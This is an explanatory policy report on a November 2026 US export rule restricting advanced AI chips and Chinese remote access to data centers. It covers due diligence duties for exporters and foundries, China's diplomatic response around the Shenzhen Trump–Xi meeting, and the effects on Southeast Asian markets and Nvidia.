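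In Indonesia, the known deals with Chinese customers involve about 15,000 chips: INF Tech's 2,304, the 6,000 that Tencent is to get from Nscale, and a cluster of more than 7,000 that ByteDance was considering. At Datasection's price of about $54,400 per chip, the chips would cost a little over $800 million. Section 744.24 would cover these deals in any country, so the five-country requirement adds a burden only for Indonesian buyers with no Chinese customers.

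Thailand has sought the same investors. In January 2025 its Board of Investment approved a TikTok data hosting project worth about $3.8 billion. As at Pecém, how the rule applies to the project may depend on who buys the chips and whether TikTok plans to use them for anything besides recommendations.

Wen (2026) argues in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that Southeast Asia has attracted data centers partly by professing neutrality. Chinese customers could use American technology there. The license requirement makes that harder, though the region's land and electricity are as useful to Google as to ByteDance.

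Brazil's government said it was studying the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The rule may affect the government's own plan to spend about R$1 billion on expanding public computing capacity for AI. The plan includes a supercomputer at the national scientific computing laboratory that could need thousands of advanced chips and is meant partly to reduce Brazil's dependence on foreign computing power. Queiroz notes that the rule makes no exception for public institutions, so Brazil may need US permission to build the supercomputer.

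### Whether the exclusion favors American cloud companies

Brazil's Redata program gives tax breaks to data centers, but Queiroz points out that a Brazilian company could qualify for it and still face a licensing hurdle that an American competitor doesn't. Malaysian companies face the same hurdle. When a license takes months and a bank won't lend without one, customers who need computing power soon will tend to choose an American company.

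The AI Diffusion Rule also favored American companies, but it required them to meet security standards and limited how much they could build abroad. According to BIS's summary, the new exclusion requires only reports.

The best argument for the exclusion is that American companies are easier to supervise. BIS can demand records from a headquarters in Seattle without asking a foreign government, and prosecutors can reach the executives. A large cloud company also has far more to lose than Megaspeed did. Since BIS has few officers abroad, it makes sense for them to focus on operators that Washington can't otherwise reach.

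But the government may not have the records it can demand. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese rentals was ByteDance's cluster in Johor with Oracle, an American company, and the monthly reports may not resolve it. As Queiroz describes them, the reports cover the equipment and the parties to the sale, so they would show that Oracle received the chips but not that ByteDance was using them.

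The argument is weaker still for small companies. Prosecutors say the defendants in the November 2025 smuggling case used a Florida company as a front, and Super Micro, whose co-founder they charged in March 2026, is based in California. An American headquarters is cheap to set up. A smuggler who used to invent a data center in Malaysia might now invent an American parent company for it, and could then export the chips with a report instead of a license.

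Ease of supervision is a good reason to treat Google differently from an unknown company with a billion-dollar order, but a weaker reason to treat every American company differently from every Malaysian one. BIS could have given YTL a reason to admit inspectors by offering the exclusion to any operator that opened its customer records and passed inspections, much as it approved "validated end users" under the earlier rules.

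## What exporters, data centers and chip manufacturers must check

Most of the November rule depends on facts about customers, such as who owns them and whom they work for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control of those customers by persons in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

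BIS describes this duty as part of complying with § 744.24, the control on data centers that serve Chinese companies. Its summary of the rule doesn't list questions to ask or documents to collect, so companies must work out which facts they would be held responsible for missing.

### When a suspicion counts as knowledge

Under BIS's general guidance, an exporter can usually rely on what a customer says unless there is a red flag. If the exporter investigates and can't resolve the red flag, it should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license. The November rule seems to change this default for advanced chips, since companies now have to look into ownership even when there is no red flag.

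A red flag, such as a buyer having no website, doesn't by itself show that the seller knew of a prohibited use, because the buyer may be new. But if the seller notices several red flags and ships without asking about them, BIS can argue that the seller was aware of a high probability of a prohibited use.

The most useful official list of warning signs for this purpose is probably a form that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025 for chip factories to use in vetting designers. It has 21 yes-or-no questions, and any "yes" that the factory can't explain is a red flag. They include:

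- Do public records contradict what the company says about its business, for example by showing only a few employees at a supposedly large firm?
- Do its managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on a US government blacklist?
- Is the order too large for a company of its size?
- Is a freight forwarder listed as the final destination?
- Is the customer paying more than the market price, or is someone in an unrelated country paying?
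- Has it refused to answer questions about who will use the product?

Only some chip designers must complete the form, but most of its questions are just as useful for an order of servers. One is whether any parent, subsidiary or ultimate owner has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Innocent companies will often answer "yes", as a German carmaker with a subsidiary in Shanghai would have to. Under § 744.24, a Chinese subsidiary doesn't make its parent Chinese, so the answer is easy to explain, but the explanation still has to be in writing.

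### What a chip seller, a server maker and a data center can find out

A chip seller such as Nvidia is often furthest from the final user. It may sell to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company, which rents to someone else. The seller should ask the server maker for the final buyer's name, the data center's address and the names of the largest expected tenants. Useful documents include the final buyer's purchase order and a signed statement of who will use the chips. If the server maker won't name the buyer, the seller can't tell whether § 744.24 applies.

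The server maker usually knows more about the site, because it has to deliver and often install the equipment. It can ask for the building's lease and evidence of sufficient power. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips uses about as much power as a hundred homes, so an order for 32 racks makes no sense for a small office building. The server maker may also know the tenant, as Aivres did in Jakarta, and it can't ignore this just because its contract is with somebody else.

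The data center operator is in the best position to know who its customers are. For each large customer, it needs a company registration, a chart of the corporate group and a list of shareholders. It also has to ask whether the customer is renting for itself or for a Chinese company.

Logins from China do not prove that a customer is headquartered there, since a company headquartered in Singapore may employ engineers in Shanghai. Payments from a Chinese company not named in the contract are more worrying.

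After delivery, the operator has the most to monitor, because a new tenant or a change in a tenant's ownership can create a license requirement. It should keep a running total of the computing power that Chinese companies rent across all its linked sites and compare it with the rule's threshold. Billing records are enough for this, so the operator doesn't need to inspect customers' programs or data unless one relies on the exception for recommender systems.

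The seller and the server maker aren't responsible for a later change they had no reason to expect. But if a support engineer finds in March that Tencent is using the servers, the company can't claim ignorance when it ships more in April. Export staff therefore need to hear from the people who handle repairs and warranty claims.

Exporters, data centers and chip manufacturers must all keep transaction records for five years. A sensible file would also contain the answers to the ownership questions, the reason for clearing each red flag and the name of whoever made the decision. Without these details, a company would struggle to show in 2030 that it had asked the right questions in 2026.

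### When careful checks aren't a defense

A company that checks carefully and is deceived has a good defense under § 744.24, which requires knowledge, but not under the license requirement for Malaysia and the other four added countries. If an exporter ships to Malaysia without a license because it honestly but wrongly believes that the buyer has an American parent, it has probably still broken the rule.

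American ownership is worth checking closely. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, cites a CBS News report that Nvidia was selling its most advanced chips to companies, including some official Nvidia partners, that were American-owned on paper but controlled by Chinese entities.

A Chinese investor could control an American company through loans, contracts or a friendly director without becoming its parent, so the company might still qualify for the exemption. But a supplier that found evidence of Chinese control would have reason to ask where the chips were going and who would use them, because § 744.24 still applies.

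### A Singapore reseller with a Chinese investor

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan gets an order from a reseller in Singapore for 50 servers with eight B200s each. At the price Datasection agreed for its Osaka site, the 400 chips would cost about $22 million. The servers will ship directly to a data center in the Philippines. Two Singaporeans own 70% of the reseller, and a fund in Shenzhen owns the other 30%. The fund also appoints two of the reseller's five directors and has lent the reseller most of the money for the order.

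The Philippines isn't one of the countries for which every buyer needs a license. But if the servers stopped at the reseller's warehouse in Singapore, the server maker would need one regardless of who owned the reseller.

The reseller has its headquarters in Singapore, and since two individuals own most of it, it doesn't seem to have a parent company. So it probably isn't Chinese under the license requirement. But the fund may still control it, so the server maker should ask for the shareholders' agreement and the loan agreement to see whether the fund can veto budgets, replace the managers or convert its loan into shares. If a conversion would give the fund 60%, the reseller could have a Chinese parent soon after the sale, or even before delivery.

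Singapore requires companies to keep a register of their controllers, and a stake of more than 25% is enough to be on it. The register isn't public, so the server maker would have to ask for a copy. (A fund with 24% might not appear, which is one reason to ask for the agreements too.)

The more important question is still who will use the chips. Their combined performance is about 14.4 million TPP, so if one Chinese company rents them all, the shipment needs a license even if the reseller is entirely Singaporean. The loan makes such a rental more likely, because a Shenzhen lender that finances a cluster in the Philippines may already have a customer in mind.

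If the data center shows that its tenant is a Philippine bank, and the fund has only the usual rights of a minority investor, the server maker can probably ship without a license. If the reseller says the tenants are confidential, the server maker should apply for a license or turn down the order. A signed promise that no tenant is Chinese wouldn't be enough, because it comes from the company whose honesty is in doubt.

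*Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) describes a growing number of Chinese technology companies that set up corporate entities in Singapore and manufacture in Malaysia. They want to be less closely associated with China, which can be an ordinary commercial aim. Chinese money in a Singaporean company is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence of smuggling.

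### What the law requires and what lawyers recommend

Companies must check their customers' ownership, resolve red flags, get a license when they need one and keep records. Those that use the exemption for American buyers in the five countries must also file reports. BIS's summary doesn't require any particular certificate, contract clause, site visit or outside audit.

Most of the lawyers' advice is about how to organize the work. Morrison Foerster tells companies to reassess their customer checks, compliance procedures, supply chains and contracts. For example, a contract clause requiring tenants to report ownership changes would be prudent, but the law doesn't require one.

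Some of the advice predates the rule. After the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) told cloud companies to expect to need stricter customer checks and records of individual transactions. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* advised cloud providers and their customers to prepare for the bill. The bill never became law, but by November a company that followed this advice would have had much of the information it needed.

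### Why chip factories have to presume the worst

A chip factory, or foundry, makes processors that other companies design. It can measure a chip's size, but it may not know how fast the chip will run or what the customer will do with it. Contracts can bar it from looking at the design files, and even with the files, a chip's performance can be hard to work out.

BIS worried that customers would take advantage of its earlier guidance, which told factories to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the limits for advanced chips. A customer could also order chips with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company combine several of them in one package.

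In October 2024, Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019.

BIS responded in January 2025 with what lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule. It applies to logic chips (which process data rather than store it) made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors. Factories have used such processes for more than a decade, so the rule covers the main processors in most new phones as well as AI chips.

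A factory that wants to ship one of these chips must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the category for the most powerful processors, and is meant for data centers. The same rule applies to companies that package and test chips for others, known as OSATs (for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test"). Unless they can overcome the presumption, they must follow the license requirements for an Nvidia H200, even if the chip is for a television. Distributors and other companies don't have to make the presumption.

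### Three ways to overcome the presumption

The factory can rely on the designer's own performance figures if the designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. To be authorized, a designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country belonging to one of two groups made up mostly of US allies. It can't be located in a D:5 country or Macau, or have an ultimate parent from any of those places. It also has to give the factory information about itself, including answers for the vetting form. The factory sends that form to BIS every quarter, along with the quantities it has sold.

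The factory can also package the chip itself outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 if the product contains no high-bandwidth memory. (As published in January 2025, the text skips 2028.)

Or an approved packaging company can package the chip and confirm the number of transistors, with the same limits. The 24 approved companies include TSMC, Samsung and Amkor.

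Nobody literally counts the transistors. The factory multiplies the area of the chip by the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimeter, then adds up all the advanced logic chips in the package:

transistor count = transistors per mm² × area in mm²

If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter, a chip of 250 mm² counts as 25 billion and passes. Two of them in one package count as 50 billion and fail. The formula uses the highest density the process allows, so a loosely packed chip can fail even if it really has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (An H100 has 80 billion, so this method wouldn't help anyone trying to pass it off as a phone chip.)

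The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) always meant authorized status to be temporary. Designers originally had until April 13, 2026 to apply for approval to keep it. The bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31. Applicants can then remain authorized for 180 days, so a designer that applies on the last day can keep its status until about the end of June 2027. BIS may not have decided on its application by then.

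### What the November rule removes

The November rule stops factories and packaging companies from using the transistor count for designers from certain places. According to Electronic Times' *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), a South Korean trade press report, this applies to designers that are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, D:1, D:4 or D:5 countries, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Only the route for approved and authorized designers remains for them.

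| Designer | How a factory could overcome the presumption before | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia or another approved company | The designer's own figures | No change |
| A Japanese startup with authorized status | The designer's own figures, with quarterly reports | No change while the status lasts |
| An unapproved company in the Philippines | Transistor count | No change |
| An unapproved company in Malaysia or Singapore | Transistor count | Designer must first get approval |
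| A company in China | Transistor count | No route left |

Electronic Times explains that the purpose is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from factories in South Korea or Taiwan. These companies would split their designs into pieces with transistor counts below the limit. BIS says more generally that it wants to oversee companies from certain countries when they use advanced factories elsewhere.

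The change seems to affect companies in China most. Until November, TSMC could make a phone processor with 15 billion transistors for a Chinese designer if TSMC or an approved packaging company confirmed the transistor count. TSMC can no longer rely on that count, and BIS doesn't accept designers with a Chinese headquarters or parent company for the approved list. If Electronic Times has described the change fully, every such chip now needs a license, including chips for phones and cars.

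Designers in the five added countries are in a better position because they can apply for approval. They must give BIS details of their ownership, any business with governments or militaries, and the chips they expect to design. They must also agree to inspections by US officials. The committee that reviews applications considers the strength of export controls in the designer's country, which might count against a Malaysian company because Malaysia has difficulty tracking AI chips.

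The change could affect companies with no interest in AI data centers. Tan (2026), in *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus*, reports that Malaysian designers and Singapore's Quest Global have joined a group of companies working with Rapidus, which is developing a 2-nanometer process. The change covers any logic chip made with that process. If a Malaysian startup orders a small camera chip, Rapidus can no longer clear the chip by packaging it and confirming its transistor count.

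But the presumption matters less now that BIS has repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. Rapidus could probably ship the camera chips directly to a customer in Germany without a license, as long as no Chinese company was involved. It would need a license to send them to the startup in Malaysia. The manufacturing exception that BIS kept might not help, because since January 2025 it has covered 3A090.a chips only if the designer is approved or authorized.

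SkyeChip, a Malaysian chip designer, expects no material impact from the new restrictions, according to Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions*. Electronic Times is more worried about Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging companies, six of which are on the approved list. They can still confirm transistor counts for a Philippine customer, but not for a Singaporean one, so they may lose orders from small designers that haven't been approved.

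### Objections about cost, confidentiality and ownership

Companies had questions about the foundry rule long before BIS tightened it. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) included a section of comments and questions on the factory checks. BIS had presented the rule as an answer to earlier complaints from companies, which had asked for clearer instructions on how to tell whether a chip was restricted.

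BIS argued that the reporting burden would be minimal because only a few factories can make such chips, and they would do the reporting for a much larger number of designers. It estimated 1,704 additional submissions a year and 385 hours of work, or less than 14 minutes each. That might be enough time to fill in the form for a familiar customer, but it is much too little to trace a new customer's owners through a holding company in the Cayman Islands. A small packaging company also has fewer lawyers than TSMC to do this work.

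BIS has a better answer on confidentiality, because a test based on manufacturing process and transistor count lets a factory clear a chip without reading the customer's design. The November rule removes that option for designers in the listed places, who must now give the US government their ownership details and product plans. Some will object to this more than to showing a supplier their design.

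Data center tenants have a similar complaint, since they may not want the operator to know who their investors are or to identify them to a chip supplier. The operator could reduce the problem by giving the supplier only the total computing power that Chinese companies rent. The supplier would then have to trust the operator's figures, which is reasonable if the operator is a large, established cloud company but not if it is an unknown one.

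The answers are least satisfactory on how Chinese "control", which companies have to look for, differs from a Chinese parent, which can trigger the license requirement. BIS's summary doesn't explain how large a minority stake has to be before it matters, or what to do about a fund whose own investors are secret. A numerical threshold would be easier to apply, but evaders would also know exactly how much they could own.

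Companies can raise these points in their comments on the November rule and can submit business secrets in a separate confidential version. They may have trouble getting informal help in the meantime. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), published a week before the rule came out, found that the Commerce Department was emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. Until BIS says more about control, careful suppliers will probably turn away some customers who don't need a license, because explaining a Chinese minority investor may cost more than a small order is worth.

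## China's response and the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen

The day after BIS released the November rule, China's government condemned it and threatened to retaliate. Two days after the threat, President Xi Jinping held friendly talks with President Trump in Shenzhen. As of early December, China does not appear to have retaliated.

### The statements of November 17

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary steps" to protect China's interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's usual term for applying American law to companies outside the United States. The term fits this rule, under which a Malaysian company may need a US license to change how it uses chips in Malaysia. But China claimed similar authority in its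 October 2025 rare-earth controls, which covered foreign products containing Chinese materials.

That evening, the commerce ministry, which runs China's export controls, went further. It accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and said China would "take countermeasures" if Washington insisted on going its own way, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also asked Washington to return to negotiations.

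The ministry did not name a measure or set a deadline. Washington let the rule take effect two days later, but the ministry could still say it was waiting to see how BIS applied it.

### Whether the truce covered export controls

Both ministries said the rule went against what the two countries had agreed. Guo referred to "common understandings" between the two sides, while the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026) refers to an "important consensus" between the two heads of state. Neither ministry identified the agreement. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) interprets the commerce ministry's phrase as a veiled reference to the trade truce that Trump and Xi struck in South Korea in the fall of 2025.

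As part of that truce, the United States suspended its rule extending the Entity List to companies owned by listed companies, and China suspended its newest export controls on rare earths. But the terms the White House published included no promise to refrain from new controls on AI chips.

The promise may have been informal. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's account of an "unwritten bargain" in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals. Commerce went more than a year without adding any company to the Entity List, which fits this account.

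However, the two governments don't seem to have settled the matter. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they extended the truce by two months, to January 10, 2027. ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reported that the extension seemed to push technology restrictions and other central questions into the next round of talks. China probably had good reason to expect US restraint, but on the public evidence the November rule broke no written commitment.

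### Why the timing was awkward

BIS released the rule as Trump was setting out for Asia, as Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) noted. Several dates in the trade talks fell close together:

- On November 13 officials held the first meeting of the Board of Trade, through which the two countries plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods.
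- On November 16 BIS released the rule.
- On November 19 Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The rule took effect the same day.
- On November 27 China's suspension of a ban on mineral exports to the United States was due to end.
- In mid-December Trump and Xi were to meet again, at the G20 summit in Miami.
- On January 10, 2027 the truce was due to end.

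The November 27 deadline gave China an easy way to retaliate. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and began checking graphite exports more strictly. After the 2025 truce, it suspended these measures for a year. If it had let the suspension run out, the ban would have returned without a new announcement.

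### What else China could have done

China had several other options, and had used all of them before.

- Rare-earth licensing. In April 2025 China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Some carmakers had to stop production lines within weeks. The Straits Times credits China's export controls with helping to make Washington back down in that year's trade war. China can also slow down approvals without changing any rule, and according to Stan, US officials were already complaining that magnets were arriving too slowly.
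- Blacklists. In February 2025 China put Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, on its "unreliable entity list", and a month later it banned Illumina from exporting the machines to China.
- Investigations of American companies. China opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia in December 2024, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that the company had broken the law. According to the White House, China agreed in the truce to end its investigations of American chip companies. It could open new ones.
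- Limits on buying Nvidia chips. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. China later made companies get import licenses for the H200.

Limiting chip purchases was the weakest of these options in November 2026. Nvidia had already stopped shipping H200s to China, and Chinese companies that were about to lose rented chips would have suffered more than Nvidia from losing purchased ones too. Rare earths and gallium gave China much more leverage. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times, so American buyers can't easily get it elsewhere.

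China had also shown that it could retaliate without ending the truce. In August 2026 it responded to a series of American restrictions on Chinese telecoms companies, drones, routers and other products. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) lists the response:

- a ban on dealings with six US entities that China accused of supporting sanctions over Xinjiang
- case-by-case review of drone exports to the United States
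- a national security review of imported printers and copiers
- a halt to some factory inspections by American certification agencies

The commerce ministry called this package "overall restrained". The truce held, and the two presidents met in Washington the following month. China could therefore have issued a similar package in November, and the ministry had warned in August that new restrictions on Chinese companies would bring more countermeasures.

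### What happened in Shenzhen

Xi greeted Trump at the airport on November 18, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They met for about an hour the next day. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge."

It is unclear whether Trump and Xi discussed the rule. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither chips nor export controls. Xi called for more communication on trade and for each side to address the other's concerns, which could include chips. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

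A longer version in Korean, Xinhua's *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견..."건설적 전략 안정 관계 구축하자"* (2026), adds that Xi wanted to manage disagreements that the two sides couldn't resolve quickly, so that they didn't escalate. (In this version Xi talks about "AI" and Trump about "super intelligence", so Xinhua seems to have kept to each government's preferred term.)

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was at the meeting, described a "robust discussion" on trade but gave no specifics, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The main result on AI that Bessent reported was an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. He said the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

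Bessent also said that the spying allegations around Jensen Huang did not come up. But Diniar (2026), in *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok, Trump Akui Sempat Singgung Mundurnya Bos*, reported that Trump acknowledged mentioning Huang's resignation to Xi. Both accounts could be true if Trump mentioned the resignation without the allegations, or brought it up over the unplanned lunch described in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

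Trump's comments about chips were a little more encouraging for China but offered nothing immediate. In Shenzhen he told Fox News that he might let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China "in two or three years", once the company had something better, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). His term ends in January 2029, so he might not be the one to decide. Back in Washington on November 20, he said that only older chips should go to China and that he didn't mind if none went. He also said he was negotiating a "very comprehensive deal" with China, according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026), but gave no details.

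The rule took effect on schedule, and the United States did not soften it. Bessent said on November 20 that "the remote access has been curtailed". Initial accounts of the meeting gave no start date for the Board of Trade's tariff cuts.

### China extends the minerals suspension

On November 24, three days before the deadline, China extended its suspension of the mineral ban until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). It kept a separate ban on exports to American military users, which it had never suspended, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The same day, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing 737s, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit.

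Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said the extension roughly matched the timing of the truce. It runs 17 days longer, so China can see whether the truce survives before deciding what to do about minerals.

The extension came a day after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang and BIS blacklisted Megaspeed. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it early to send Trump a message. Wilder thought China saw the reinstatement as "a huge victory" because it suggested that Trump still believed in selling technology to China. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University disagreed that China was rewarding Huang's return. He said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and still had "a re-escalation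 switch" if Washington's next step on chips went further.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at a commerce ministry think tank, gave the newspaper the clearest explanation of the delay. He said that US agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. He added that China's response would depend on how much the American measures hurt its interests, especially those of its companies.

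China's decision not to restore the mineral ban in November makes sense given how the rule works. Data centers that already served Chinese customers have until February 17 to get licenses, so many Chinese companies had not yet lost any computing power. BIS could also approve many of the applications. Restoring the ban in November would have used one of China's strongest measures before it knew how much harm the rule would do. Xi also had domestic reasons to want calm, with a Communist Party leadership congress due in 2027.

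The commerce ministry complained about export controls again on December 1 while responding to a US advisory about the risks of doing business in China. According to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026), a spokesperson said such measures ran counter to the consensus between the two leaders and urged Washington to stop introducing them. The spokesperson announced no countermeasure.

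### A bargaining chip, or a response to pressure at home?

One explanation for the timing is that Trump wanted something to trade. The United States had its own complaints, since China was behind on rare-earth deliveries and on a pledge to buy $17 billion of farm goods. A similar exchange had taken place in 2025, when Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May and lifted the restrictions in July, after China agreed to speed up rare-earth exports.

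The November rule would be easy to trade in the same way. BIS could revise the text after the comment period or approve more licenses, which would attract less attention.

There is little sign that Trump tried to trade away the rule in Shenzhen. No American official has publicly offered to relax it, and the United States got nothing obvious in return. The minerals extension continued an existing arrangement, and the Boeing order went toward an earlier promise. The two governments could still be negotiating a trade in private, perhaps as part of the "very comprehensive deal".

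Domestic pressure explains the date better. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, the Nvidia scandal was in the news every day, and *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the day of the rule's release that Congress was moving to tighten chip controls. According to Axios's sources, Trump had already approved action against suspected chip diversion in May and August, but little came of it. He met Xi in May and September, and another summit was approaching in November, when the administration acted under the added pressure of the scandal and the election defeat.

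Officials in Beijing seem to hold a similar view. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials there blamed the new restrictions partly on divisions inside the administration, which gave them a reason to stay close to Trump. That would also explain why Xi was so warm to Trump just after his government had restricted China's access to chips.

It's also possible that officials who wanted the rule published it before the summit so that Trump couldn't bargain it away there. He could have dropped a draft quietly, but withdrawing a published rule just after meeting Xi would have looked like a concession. This is speculation, though it fits the accounts of Trump's earlier approvals.

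Even if domestic pressure determined the date of the rule, Trump could use it in bargaining later, in Miami or when the truce comes up for renewal. That may become harder after the new Congress takes office in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, said the Democrats were "signalling strongly" that they would push the administration to enforce or restore strict controls on advanced chips.

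## Effects on Nvidia, cloud companies and data center builders

The November rule moved share prices in Southeast Asia within a day and slowed bank lending there within a week. Its effect on Nvidia is much harder to see, partly because Nvidia can probably sell most of the affected chips to other buyers.

### Share prices on November 17

BIS released the text on Monday, November 16, after Asian markets had closed, so investors there first reacted on Tuesday. Latiff and Kok (2026) reported these falls around midday in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble*. The MN Holdings figure is the stock's low for the day, from EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

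| Company | Business | Fall on November 17 |
|---|---|---|
| MN Holdings, Malaysia | Builds power infrastructure | Up to 19.35% |
| YTL Power, Malaysia | Electricity and data centers, Nvidia partner | Nearly 10% |
| YTL Corp, Malaysia | Parent of YTL Power | 8% |
| Frontken, Malaysia | Services for chipmakers | 4% |
| Frencken, Singapore | Supplies the chip equipment maker ASML | 3.9% |
| AEM, Singapore | Chip testing, works with Intel | 2.9% |
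| Mitsui Kinzoku and Furukawa Electric, Japan | Data center materials and components | More than 5% each |
| Delta Electronics, Asia Vital Components and Auras, Taiwan | Power supplies and cooling | More than 5% each |

November 17 is the best day for isolating the rule's effect, because Jensen Huang had resigned five days earlier and Nvidia's quarterly results came out only after Asian markets had closed. But AI shares had been falling since October. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US index, lost 5.5% on November 5, which left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

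Frencken and AEM give a rough idea of how much of the fall was due to general nervousness, since the rule has little to do with orders from ASML or Intel. If nervousness explains their falls of 3% or 4%, then the rule and YTL's own troubles would explain about six points of YTL Power's ten-point fall. Those troubles included reports linking its data centers in Johor to the Megaspeed affair. YTL Power called the reports "speculative and unsubstantiated" and "completely untrue", according to The Star's *YTL Power denies links to Nvidia controversy* (2026). The effects of the rule and the scandal on YTL can't really be separated.

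The falls in Japan and Taiwan are harder to attribute to the rule. Auras sells server cooling parts worldwide, and a server installed in Texas instead of Malaysia will need the same parts. Investors may have feared that stricter controls would follow, or they may have been selling AI-related shares in general.

The rule was never the only news that could have moved Nvidia's shares on a given day. On November 17 Huang said he was willing to return, the board refused, the company published its results, and the Wall Street Journal reported an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Huang's reinstatement and the blacklisting of Megaspeed followed on November 23. By December 4 the Nasdaq was at 24,187, according to Xinhua, less than 1% below its November 5 close. The broad US market therefore shows no obvious sign of an effect from the rule, though such a large index could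 hide a large loss at a few companies.

### Why billing addresses mislead

A cloud company in Singapore might order servers for a site in Johor, Malaysia, and rent them to ByteDance engineers in Beijing. Nvidia may bill the company in Singapore and ship the chips to a factory in Taiwan, which builds the servers and sends them to Johor. A breakdown of Nvidia's sales by billing address would then list the sale under Singapore, and a breakdown by delivery would list it under Taiwan, so neither would show that the chips are in Malaysia or used from China.

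In February 2025 Singapore's government said that customers there accounted for 22% of Nvidia's sales but that only 1% of its chips physically arrived there, Latiff and Kok wrote. If the same shares applied to the quarter that ended on October 25, about $25 billion of Nvidia's revenue would be at risk based on where customers are, or just over $1 billion based on where the chips arrive.

### How much Nvidia could lose

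In earlier estimates, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to be renting about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and King counted about 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. On those numbers, Chinese companies would be renting about 5% of the total.

The institute's growth forecast leads to a similar estimate. The institute expected rentals to grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027 if nothing changed, which is about 720,000 B200s. At the price Datasection agreed for its Osaka site, those would cost $39 billion. That is about 9% of Nvidia's data center sales at last quarter's rate, but between 5% and 6% of its revenue if the company grows as fast as it expects to. Both percentages are probably too high, because Datasection's price includes the rest of the server and newer chips provide more computing power per dollar.

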